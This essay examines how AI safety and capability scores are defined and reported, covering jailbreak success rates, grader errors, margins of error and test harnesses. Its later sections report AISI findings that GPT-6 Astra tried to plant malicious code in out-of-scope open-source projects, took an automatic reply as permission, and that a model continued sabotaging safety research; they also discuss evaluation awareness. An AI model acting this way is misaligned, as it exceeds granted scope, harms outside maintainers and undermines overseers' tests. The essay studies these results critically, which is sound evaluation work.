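If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in K = 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. One tester can send each prompt once and report an attack success rate of 1%, while another sends each prompt 100 times, counts it as a success if any attempt works, and reports 63%. They can both be right about the same model. On 200 prompts, the first would expect about 2 successes and the second about 127.

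The 63% figure holds only if every prompt has the same 1% chance on each attempt. Suppose instead that the model always complies with 2 of the 200 prompts and never with the other 198. The rate is then 1% for a single attempt and still 1% for 100 attempts. When 1% is the average across prompts, the rate for 100 attempts can be anywhere from 1% to 63%. Readers therefore can't convert one rate into the other unless the publisher gives results for each prompt.

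Nguyen and colleagues measured how large the effect can be. When they sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B once each, without any jailbreak, none of their three graders recorded a success. When they then collected 100 replies to each request, the phrase search found a success for every request, and the AI grader found one for half of them. Some of the replies were incoherent or irrelevant, so the phrase search certainly overcounted successes.

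Which rate to publish, like the choice between an average and a worst case, depends on whether the claim is about ordinary use or a determined attacker. Either way, the definition should give the number of attempts.

### Comparisons of unlike rates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that many comparisons of attack success rates are between rates that measure different things. They begin with the example of a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. Those figures would not show that the new treatment is better if the researchers had counted survival after two years for the new treatment and after three years for the old one. A larger trial would not fix the problem, because the two percentages would still estimate different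 things.

In statistics, an estimand is the quantity that a number is meant to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues say a comparison of attack success rates is sound only if the estimands are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate accurately measures its estimand (measurement validity).

In one comparison, a new jailbreak method had a success rate of 89% and an older method 31%. The older method was graded on a single reply to each prompt, while the new one was graded on the most promising of 392 replies, as picked by a scoring model. Even a method with a 1% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts about 98% of the time. Both figures may be correct, but they don't show that the new method is more effective.

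Another study gave jailbreak methods about 50 attempts but sent the plain request, its baseline, only once. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts on one of the models. It succeeded on 83% of the prompts, compared with 88% for the best method in the original study. The comparison is rough because they used different sampling settings and a different grader, but it suggests that much of the apparent advantage of elaborate methods may come from the extra attempts.

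Technical labels don't reliably prevent such mistakes. Some papers use "Top-1" for the share of prompts on which at least one of several methods succeeds, while another uses it for the success rate of the single best method. If two methods each succeed on 10 of 200 prompts, with no overlap, the first definition gives 10% and the second gives 5%.

Equal numbers of attempts would still not make every comparison fair. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, some methods do a great deal of computation before they produce a reply. Someone who cares about what an attacker can achieve with a fixed amount of computation might reasonably compare methods at equal computation instead. That is a different estimand, and a good one if the publisher names it.

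Chouldechova and colleagues limit their criticism to rates that people might compare. A tester who only wants to show that a model can fail needs one convincing example, and the number of attempts matters much less. The paper's experiments use old models, mainly from the Llama 2 family, so the percentages are poor evidence about current systems, but the argument about estimands doesn't depend on the models' age.

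### When the grader makes mistakes

Two rates with the same definition can still differ because of errors in the grading. Let α be the true share of replies that fail, TPR the share of those failures that the grader catches, and FPR the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly marks as failures. Then the expected result is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each fail on exactly half of the prompts, and a single grader judges about 80% of each model's replies correctly. The measured failure rates can still be 46% and 60%. This happens if the grader catches 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its acceptable replies, but catches 90% of the second model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its acceptable replies. Using the same grader for every system, as the International Network advises, therefore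 doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. A publisher also needs to check the grader separately on each model.

The choice of grader can reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based grader gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT grader gave 64% and 36%.

Grader error alone could explain the gap in the invented example. Suppose both sides graded the same 200 replies, and 16 of them gave the forbidden help, so the true number of refusals is 184, or 92%. The developer's grader catches 12 of the 16 and flags no harmless replies, so it reports 188 refusals, or 94%. The outsider's grader catches all 16 but also flags 6 harmless replies, so it reports 178, or 89%.

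False alarms matter most when failures are rare. If a grader wrongly flags 5% of acceptable replies, a model that never fails will get a measured failure rate of about 5%, so the test can't support a claim of 99% safety. Repeated attempts make this worse. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of replies, independently each time, then 100 attempts per prompt will produce at least one recorded failure on about 63% of prompts, even if the model never failed.

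Graders also miss failures. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, human readers found that 27% of the replies in one collection complied with the request, while the reference AI grader found 16.5% for the same replies. In a second collection, the figures were 28% and 15%. The samples read by humans were small, but the grader's figure was lower both times. Al Hasan and Biswas found that their two AI graders agreed well about refusals of harmless prompts but much less about harmful compliance, which matters more for safety.

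The remedy is to have people check a random sample of the grader's verdicts, including replies it passed. A developer that rechecks only the 12 replies marked as failures can find false alarms but not missed failures. For a test with 200 replies, the specialists might as well read all of them.

### Whether the count deserves its name

Even a well-defined and accurately graded score may lack construct validity, meaning that it may not measure the property it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, and a metric that scores the task. In the GSM8K benchmark, these are mathematical reasoning, school word problems and exact match. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but ask for greater clarity where people interpret it as a test of logical reasoning.

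Their evidence comes from a systematic review. They used keywords and AI screening to narrow down 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 benchmarks that remained. Of these, 78.2% defined the phenomenon being measured. The reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions contested, meaning that the phenomenon, such as "harmlessness", had many possible definitions or no clear one. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

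Bean and colleagues describe the 47.8% figure for contested definitions as a share of the stated definitions in one place and as a share of all benchmarks in another. If the first is correct, about 37% of the benchmarks had a contested definition, 41% had a widely accepted one, and 22% had none. So most benchmark papers define what they measure, but other people would often define it differently. Bean and colleagues still recommend stating a contested definition, because it tells readers how to interpret the result. They also suggest saying what the definition excludes.

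An Oxford research group claims on its web page about Bean and colleagues' review that "most benchmarks don't measure what matters". The review doesn't establish this. A benchmark can measure its target well even if nobody has written down why. The reviewers also didn't cover tests that companies release without peer review, which include many of the safety tests in system cards. They agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them assessed independently (a kappa of 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

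Their eight recommendations are easy to apply to the invented refusal test.

| Recommendation | In the invented example |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Say what counts as a refusal and what the test leaves out |
| Measure only that phenomenon | Make sure that garbled replies don't pass as refusals |
| Build a representative set of items | Choose the 200 prompts from a described range of requests, and check that each is harmful |
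| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Say whether the prompts come from an older benchmark, and what the developer changed |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some prompts private, and test whether the model has seen the others |
| Use statistics to compare models | Publish the uncertainty of the 94% |
| Analyse the errors | Read the 12 failures and look for a pattern |
| Justify construct validity | Explain why refusing these prompts is evidence of safety |

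Chouldechova and colleagues found that checking whether prompts are harmful is necessary. They read a widely used set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found requests for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the 10 prompts in the political activities category, they judged that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly acceptable. Answering those two would still make a model look less safe.

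Another way to examine construct validity is to check whether tests of the same property agree. Desai and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the paper about attack success rates, compared how 56 benchmarks rank models. Tests labelled "refusal" often agreed weakly or not at all. The researchers think refusal may be several different properties, so they don't take this as proof that the tests are bad. Tests that used an AI model to grade free-text answers agreed with each other more than tests of the same concept did, which suggests that the grading method influences the rankings.

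They also found that accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure bias, correlates more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A typical BBQ question gives too little information to answer, and the correct choice is to say so. A model may get it wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report with a new commercial model. They would claim less, and be easier to believe, if they called it "accuracy on questions about ambiguous social situations".

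### The 94% claim, rewritten

Suppose that in the invented example the developer sent each prompt once and an AI model graded the replies. It found 178 plain refusals, 10 refusals that also gave partial help, and 12 full answers. Two chemists then read all 200 replies and decided that four of the supposed plain refusals were really full answers. An honest version of the invented claim could be:

> If we count replies that gave only part of the requested information as refusals, our model refused 188 of 200 harmful prompts (94%), with one attempt per prompt. If we count only replies that gave none of it, the model refused 178 (89%). An AI model graded the replies. Two chemists also read all of them and found four full answers that the grader had counted as refusals, which lowers the figures to 92% and 87%.

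If the outsider counted partial help as a failure, the dispute is over, because the developer's own report now includes the 89% figure. The developer still has to choose a headline figure. The stricter definition is better for a decision about safety, and if the developer trusts the chemists more than its grader, it should lead with their count, which would make the headline 87%. Leading with 94% would be accurate but hard to defend after the developer had read the chemists' verdicts.

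A press officer could fairly object that the definitions make the finding hard to pick out. The announcement has grown from seven words and one number to nearly 60 words and four percentages, and many readers won't know which percentage to remember. Putting the definition first achieves little if it is so long that people skip it.

The usual reply, that one clause is enough, is right about the definition of a refusal but not about everything else that matters about the score. For instance, the developer could write, "Counting partial answers as refusals, our model refused 94% of 200 harmful prompts." The first five words tell readers about the choice that accounts for the difference between 94% and 89%. But the sentence leaves "harmful" undefined and omits the chemists' corrections, which need a sentence of their own.

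A workable rule is to open with the choice that would change the number most and put the others directly after it. In this example, partial compliance changes the result by five points and the grader's mistakes change it by two, so partial compliance comes first. If the developer had counted any failure in 100 attempts, the number of attempts would probably come first instead. Some measures need a longer opening. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability. A shorter definition would leave out either the human working time or the probability.

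## Naming the cases over which a result holds

An announcement can define a refusal precisely without specifying which requests the model refuses. The developer in the invented example can make claims about requests beyond its 200 prompts only by treating those prompts as a sample from a larger population of cases, called the task distribution.

A model's overall refusal rate depends on the mix of prompts, because it refuses some kinds of request more often than others. Suppose the invented test had 160 prompts about weapons, of which the model refused 156 (97.5%), and 40 about poisons, of which it refused 32 (80%). Overall, it refused 188 of 200, or 94%. At those rates, an outsider who wrote 100 prompts on each topic would expect about 178 refusals, or 89%. Both overall figures are right for their own mix of prompts, but a reader who doesn't know the mix can't use either to predict how often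 the model will refuse other prompts.

The developer could avoid the problem by reporting only that the model refused 188 of these 200 prompts, since that claim doesn't cover any other prompts. But people mostly care about a refusal test for what it suggests about untested requests, and a developer that makes a claim about those requests should say which ones it means.

### Two kinds of accuracy

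*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) gives separate names to two claims about accuracy. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on a benchmark's own questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on all the potential questions like them. The average score can estimate either, but the uncertainty is different for each.

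As an extreme case, suppose the model in the invented example always refuses the same 188 prompts and always complies with the other 12. Its benchmark accuracy is then exactly 94%, but its generalized accuracy is still uncertain, because the model might comply with 8 or 17 prompts in another set of 200 of the same kind.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general rule. For n questions with K attempts at each,

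variance of the score = (B + W/K) / n

where B is the variance of the success rate from question to question, and W is the average variance of repeated answers to the same question. An estimate of generalized accuracy needs both terms. For benchmark accuracy, B drops out because the questions are fixed.

In the version of the invented example where the developer sent each prompt three times and 30 prompts got mixed replies, the 95% margin is about 1.8 points for the 200 prompts themselves and 2.1 points for prompts like them. More attempts per prompt would shrink the first margin towards zero, but only adding prompts could bring the second below about 1.1 points.

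Miller, who works at Anthropic, borrowed standard methods from other experimental sciences. AI developers usually printed the highest score in bold without necessarily checking whether chance could explain the lead. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models was an exception in giving confidence intervals, but Miller found that some were probably too narrow and others too wide. Miller proposed treating the questions as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" and printing a standard error in parentheses beneath each score.

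That super-population is the weak point of the method. People usually write or collect test questions rather than draw them at random from a list. If the developer's safety team made up the 200 prompts in March, the margin strictly applies to other prompts that the same team might have made up in March. The arithmetic can't show whether those resemble what real users ask, but a description of how the team wrote its prompts would help readers judge.

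### What NIST found on 22 models

Keller and colleagues tried several ways of calculating the intervals on 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual questions). NIST's summary of the publication, *New Report*, compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond.

| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalized accuracy |
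|---|---|---|
| Simple average, with the error computed from the spread across questions | Too wide | Valid, but the widest of the three |
| Average that uses repeated attempts at each question | Valid | Valid, and narrower |
| Mixed model | Not part of the comparison | Narrowest, but requires more assumptions |

Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The developer of the higher-scoring model in such a pair could truthfully say that it beat the other on GPQA-Diamond, but would not have shown that it is better at graduate-level science questions of that kind in general.

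The mixed model (in full, a generalized linear mixed model) estimates how able each AI model is and how difficult each question is. In a simple version,

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

where p is the chance that a given AI model answers a given question correctly, a is the AI model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. The analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve, estimates how wide the curve is, and then averages p over the whole curve to get generalized accuracy. The assumed curve stands in for the questions that nobody asked.

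These estimates also help people examine the benchmark itself. In NIST's data, chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions, and the question writers' difficulty labels correlated only weakly with difficulty for the models. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on reading small tables and one on spotting invalid arguments, a set of models averaged about 83%. On the table task, results were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question but varied more between questions. To get a more precise score, a tester would therefore gain relatively more from adding questions on the table task and relatively more from adding attempts on the logic task.

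I would be wary of assuming a bell curve in a refusal test, because a model may refuse almost every prompt every time but hardly ever refuse a few unusual ones.

NIST says that mixed models come with some ways to check their assumptions, and a developer that uses such a model should report the results of those checks.

### The margin on 94%

For a single attempt at each prompt, the standard error of a percentage is

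SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.94 and n = 200, this is about 1.7 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 3.3 points, so the refusal rate for prompts like these is probably between 90.7% and 97.3%. (Comparing two runs on the same prompts requires a different calculation.)

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. Suppose instead that the developer chose 20 topics and wrote ten paraphrases of one request for each. A model that refuses one wording will often refuse the other nine, so the extra wordings add less information than new topics would. The usual correction multiplies the variance by the design effect,

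1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts per topic and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same topic. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The margin grows by the square root of that, to about 7.7 points, and the 200 prompts are worth only about 36 independent ones.

Adding 7.7 points to 94% gives an upper limit above 100%, because the simple formula works badly for small samples with scores near 0% or 100%. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative that stays between 0% and 100%, runs from about 81% to 98%.

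Real tests show effects of this size. Miller compared standard errors with and without the correction on three benchmarks. The corrected error was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. It was 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. The MGSM figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, which would make the margin in the invented example 6.2 points.

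A language model can produce ten paraphrases in seconds, so a large number of prompts is not very impressive by itself. Miller suggests reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions, here "200 prompts, 20 topics". Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, a test needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two models.

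### No failures in 300

If a model refuses all of 300 harmful prompts, the standard error formula gives zero, which would mean that the model never fails. A more sensible approach is to work out how high the true failure rate could be before a clean result became surprising. If the rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

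For n = 300, the limit is just under 1%. A perfect score on 300 prompts is therefore compatible with about one failure in 100 requests, or about 10,000 failures a day for a service that receives a million such requests daily. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean tests.

Paraphrases weaken this result too. If the 300 prompts covered 30 topics with ten wordings each, and the correlation were again 0.5, the limit would be about 5%. The developer can't estimate the correlation from a clean result, because every verdict is the same, so it has to take a figure from another test or assume a high one. Grading errors also raise the limit, from 1% to about 1.7% if the prompts are independent and the grader catches only 60% of failures.

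These limits apply only to cases like those tested. When AISI tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, it found no unprompted sabotage by any of them. It also tested whether models would continue a sabotage attempt that was already under way, and Claude Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time. The first result was good evidence about whether models would start sabotage in those tasks, but it would have been a poor guide to whether they would continue it.

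OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### What the margin leaves out

None of these formulas has a term for the difference between the tested cases and other cases. A developer could test a million English prompts, get a margin of error of a small fraction of a point, and still know almost nothing about the refusal rate in Zulu. The same applies to kinds of users the test left out, such as chemists who phrase a request in technical language. Publishing separate results for each language and type of harm helps because readers can weight them for their own mix of requests, but it doesn't help with groups the developer never tested.

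Attackers cause a different problem because they choose their prompts according to what works. If 12 of the 200 invented prompts get a harmful answer, an attacker who finds one of them can reuse and share it. The refusal rate for that attacker's later requests may be close to zero, even though 94% is still a fair estimate for prompts written without such feedback. A developer who wants to claim anything about attackers has to let people attack the model and report how skilled they were and how long they had.

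Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to deal with. Suppose a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts when it recognises a test and 70% when it doesn't. Adding more prompts that it recognises as tests would only make the estimate of the 94% more precise. Testers can look for signs of awareness in the model's written reasoning, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. The problem may be growing. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

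### The conditions behind 29.2%

In September 2026, AISI published a result on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that in 29.2% of runs the model completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others use. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

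AISI's technical report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), describes the conditions in detail. The models faced difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. The 29.2% is the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an open-source project outside the test's scope, including attempts that the simulated maintainer blocked.

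| Condition | What AISI did | How the figure might change otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Had a model write 100, with guidance on what was likely to draw out the behaviour | Probably lower in ordinary work |
| Safeguards | Turned off OpenAI's cyber classifiers | Lower, since the classifiers would probably have blocked much of the activity |
| Scope | Listed the networks in scope, without expressly excluding everything else | Much lower with an explicit exclusion |
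| Length | Stopped each run after at most 200 turns | Possibly higher with more time, since some runs ended at an earlier stage of the attack |
| Requests for permission | Sent an automatic reply telling the model to use its best judgement | Unknown, but a person could have refused |
| Environment | Had other language models simulate every tool and website | Unknown, because the model may have noticed |

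AISI measured the effect of the scope instructions by adding the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the ten scenarios that had most often produced the behaviour in early testing. Attacks on out-of-scope targets fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. This drop is larger than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in the main result, though it was measured on a different set of scenarios. The news headline's phrase "despite being told not to" describes those 4 runs, where the instructions included the added line, much better than the 29.2%.

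Some other figures in AISI's report also come from the ten selected scenarios. GPT-6 Astra asked for permission in 82% of the runs of those scenarios and treated the automatic reply as permission in 44%. Neither percentage is an estimate for all 100 scenarios or for the model's ordinary use.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two newer models. AISI ran each scenario five times, so 100 scenarios would give 500 runs. The margin of error on 29.2% would be about 4 points if the runs were independent, and about 9 if all five runs of a scenario ended the same way. Both are much smaller than the 23-point gap. The zero for GPT-5.5 is less certain because it comes from a smaller subset of scenarios. If that subset had produced 50 independent runs, for example, a true rate of nearly 6% would still be possible.

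Souly and colleagues consider simulation awareness the main limitation, and it could have raised or lowered the 29.2% figure. They think it may have driven some of the attacks, since a model that believes nothing is real has less reason to hold back. However, AISI had earlier disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Similar behaviour can therefore occur outside simulations, but 29.2% is not an estimate of how often it does.

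OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that a simulation of 54,218 tasks produced 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the newer model as significantly less likely to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace settings. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but both sets of results can be true. GPT-6 Astra may well behave better than its predecessor on most tasks and worse when it is stuck on a hard cybersecurity challenge with an apparent way out. This evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that either model is safer than the other.

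A short summary of AISI's result could keep its most important conditions: "GPT-6 Astra tried to plant malicious code outside the permitted scope in 29% of runs in simulated cybersecurity challenges designed to draw out this behaviour, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off."

### One network, many runs

In AISI's next major cyber result, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network called Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December. A perfect success rate has the same weakness as a perfect safety record, since the true rate may be lower. Ten successes in ten independent runs, for instance, would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%.

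More runs would narrow that range, but only for Zero Energy. For a claim about company networks in general, AISI had a sample of one, however many times it repeated the test. All the runs belong to a single cluster in the clustering formula, so they don't show how much results vary between networks.

AISI disclosed that the network was unusual. It was small, had no real users or cloud identity providers, and ran automated protection without security staff to respond to an attack. AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened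 organisation, or as evidence that it could evade a capable security team. He still urged organisations to strengthen their defences, which is reasonable because a result can justify precautions without establishing a general success rate.

### Constraints on generality

Psychologists face the same problem when they test a few hundred students and write about people in general. In *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) proposed that every primary research article include a statement that identifies and justifies the population to which its findings apply. This population includes situations and test materials as well as people. They argued that without such a statement, readers are left to assume the broadest possible generalisation.

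Such a statement is stricter than a list of limitations. Under the definition in FORRT's glossary entry *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, readers may assume that any condition the statement leaves out doesn't affect whether the result will replicate. Suppose the developer in the invented example limits its claim to single-message English requests about household poisons and doesn't mention spelling. It has then implicitly predicted that the model will refuse misspelt requests about as often as correctly spelt ones. If an outsider adds spelling mistakes and the refusal rate falls to 70%, the claim was wrong, and the developer can't dismiss the result by adding "correctly spelt" afterwards.

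A statement made in advance also helps settle what counts as a fair rerun. *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018) points out that once a study is done, researchers often can't decide whether it was a direct replication, because they can interpret any difference in procedure as important or trivial. An outsider who writes new English prompts about household poisons would be testing the invented claim itself, while one who translates them into Zulu would be testing whether the claim can be extended.

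A developer could abuse such statements by limiting them to the cases its model handled well. In the version with weapons and poisons, it could drop the poisons and claim 97.5%. Writing the statement before the test makes this harder, as does having to justify the population. In *Guidelines and Examples for Writing an Effective Constraints on Generality Section*, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) asks authors for reasons to expect that findings will or won't vary with the characteristics of the sample. A developer whose users ask about poisons would struggle to justify leaving them out.

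Nobody can list every condition that might matter, so the statement should concentrate on those that people have good reason to suspect, such as language, length of conversation, persistence and safeguards. AI developers also need to name the model version, because they replace their models much faster than human populations change. For the invented test, if the 200 prompts covered 20 household poisons with ten wordings each, the developer could follow its definition of a refusal with this sentence:

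> We estimate that our March checkpoint, with all safeguards on, refuses between 81% and 98% of single-message requests in English about household poisons. We have not tested other languages, longer conversations, people who keep rephrasing a refused request, or later checkpoints.

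## Whose test setup the headline number should come from

Even when a publisher names the harness behind a score, people can still disagree about which harness it should have used. OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs reasoning benchmarks, disagreed about this in 2026 over the ARC-AGI-3 test. By September the foundation had measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. That 37-point gap is much larger than the 15-point gap Epoch AI found on SWE-bench Verified.

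ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players must explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. When the foundation introduced the benchmark in March, it reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that humans could solve every game, while leading models scored below 1%. The score compares a model's actions with those of human testers rather than measuring the share of games solved, so a model that takes unnecessary actions loses marks even on levels it completes. A typical person wouldn't score 100% either, as OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

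### How two settings changed the score

ARC Prize began with one deliberately plain harness. The technology news site The Decoder reported at the launch that every model got the same prompt and that the official leaderboard excluded custom-built harnesses. ARC Prize wanted to measure the intelligence of the model, not of the engineers who build software around it. In tests with Duke University that supported the rule, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness was designed for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

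Under these rules, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July. Anthropic's model held the record at the time with 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Sol had already beaten commercial video games such as Pokémon FireRed, so OpenAI's engineers looked at how it was playing. They published their explanation in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

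Sol writes private reasoning before each action, but the harness discarded it after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a record of past moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, and Sol began to lose that record too. OpenAI switched on two settings in its API, the interface through which other software uses its models. "Retained reasoning" keeps the private reasoning in the conversation, and "compaction" summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

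The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2% and Sol's own 7.8%. Both comparisons mix two harnesses and two sets of games. The 38.3% comes from the public games, while the other two scores come from the Semi-Private set, which ARC Prize keeps from the public but has to send to the companies' servers during a test. The right baseline is 13.3%, Sol's score on the public games without OpenAI's settings. Those settings nearly tripled the score, but using 7.8% as the baseline makes the gain look fivefold. ARC Prize describes the public games as the harder set, yet Sol did better on them in the same harness. The 38.3% is therefore poor evidence that Sol would have beaten Opus 5 on the hidden games.

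In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the Semi-Private games in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at every level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Adapter (nearest $1,000) |
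|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The adapter was cheaper at every level and always led by at least 35 points. ARC Prize scores a single run rather than averaging several, so the small differences between the adapter's scores mean little. The 17.5% at low effort is also hard to interpret, since it is half of Astra's score with no reasoning effort.

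With effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. At that setting, the model should have little private reasoning to preserve, so the gain probably comes mainly from how the adapter handles the rest of the conversation. This is a guess, because ARC Prize's announcement doesn't separate the effects of the two features.

### The case for a common harness

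If every model gets the same interface, a difference in score is more likely to come from the models, and a company can't improve its position by assigning more engineers to the software. The Standard harness also keeps the model's memory in notes that outsiders can read, while the adapter keeps part of it in reasoning that ARC Prize can't see. ARC Prize adds that a future AGI, a system able to learn any skill as efficiently as a human, should be able to solve the games with the minimal interface.

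The weak point of this argument is that the same interface can handicap some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, so removing it may lower their scores more than a rival's. The Decoder reported that it was unresolved whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's already offered. If so, the two models did not have equivalent test setups, and Opus 5's lead over Sol in July came partly from the difference in interfaces.

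### The case for the provider's own features

OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. A test without them measures the model in a setup that most of its customers never use.

A bare harness can also lead researchers to the wrong diagnosis. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces to find out why the two models had failed. OpenAI followed that example with Sol and concluded that the harness had caused much of the confusion. Similarly, GPT-NeoX-20B seemed ignorant of school science until Biderman and colleagues stopped asking it to answer by choosing a letter.

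OpenAI also has a good defense against the charge that it tuned its settings to the test. It demonstrated the settings on the public games, and ARC Prize then obtained the 99.9% on hidden games. The International Network likewise recommends using separate items for tuning and for the final score.

In July, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's case. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that people build to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He allowed general API settings if nobody had developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every API user could switch them on. He said that letting each provider use different settings creates a parity problem, but one he could accept "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

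The forbidden kind of harness can score very high. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a "Human Intelligence Harness", into which the foundation built as much human knowledge of the games as it could. It scored 95.3% on the public games in April, when models in the official harness were below 1% on the hidden ones. But general features don't guarantee a good score. The foundation also adapted OpenClaw, a general agent harness, to play the games with memory and tools for running code, and it scored 5.2%.

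Chollet's line is blurry at the word "adapted", because any general software needs some adjustment before it can play these games. A practical check is to run the same code on a game its builders have never seen, as the test with Duke did. A harness whose score drops from 97.1% to 0% is on the wrong side of the line.

### The comparison that spread

OpenAI's announcement page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in one table row. In a footnote, OpenAI says it changed two settings for Astra to match real-world performance. The footnote leaves out that the other two scores come from the Standard harness, and that Astra scored 62.7% there.

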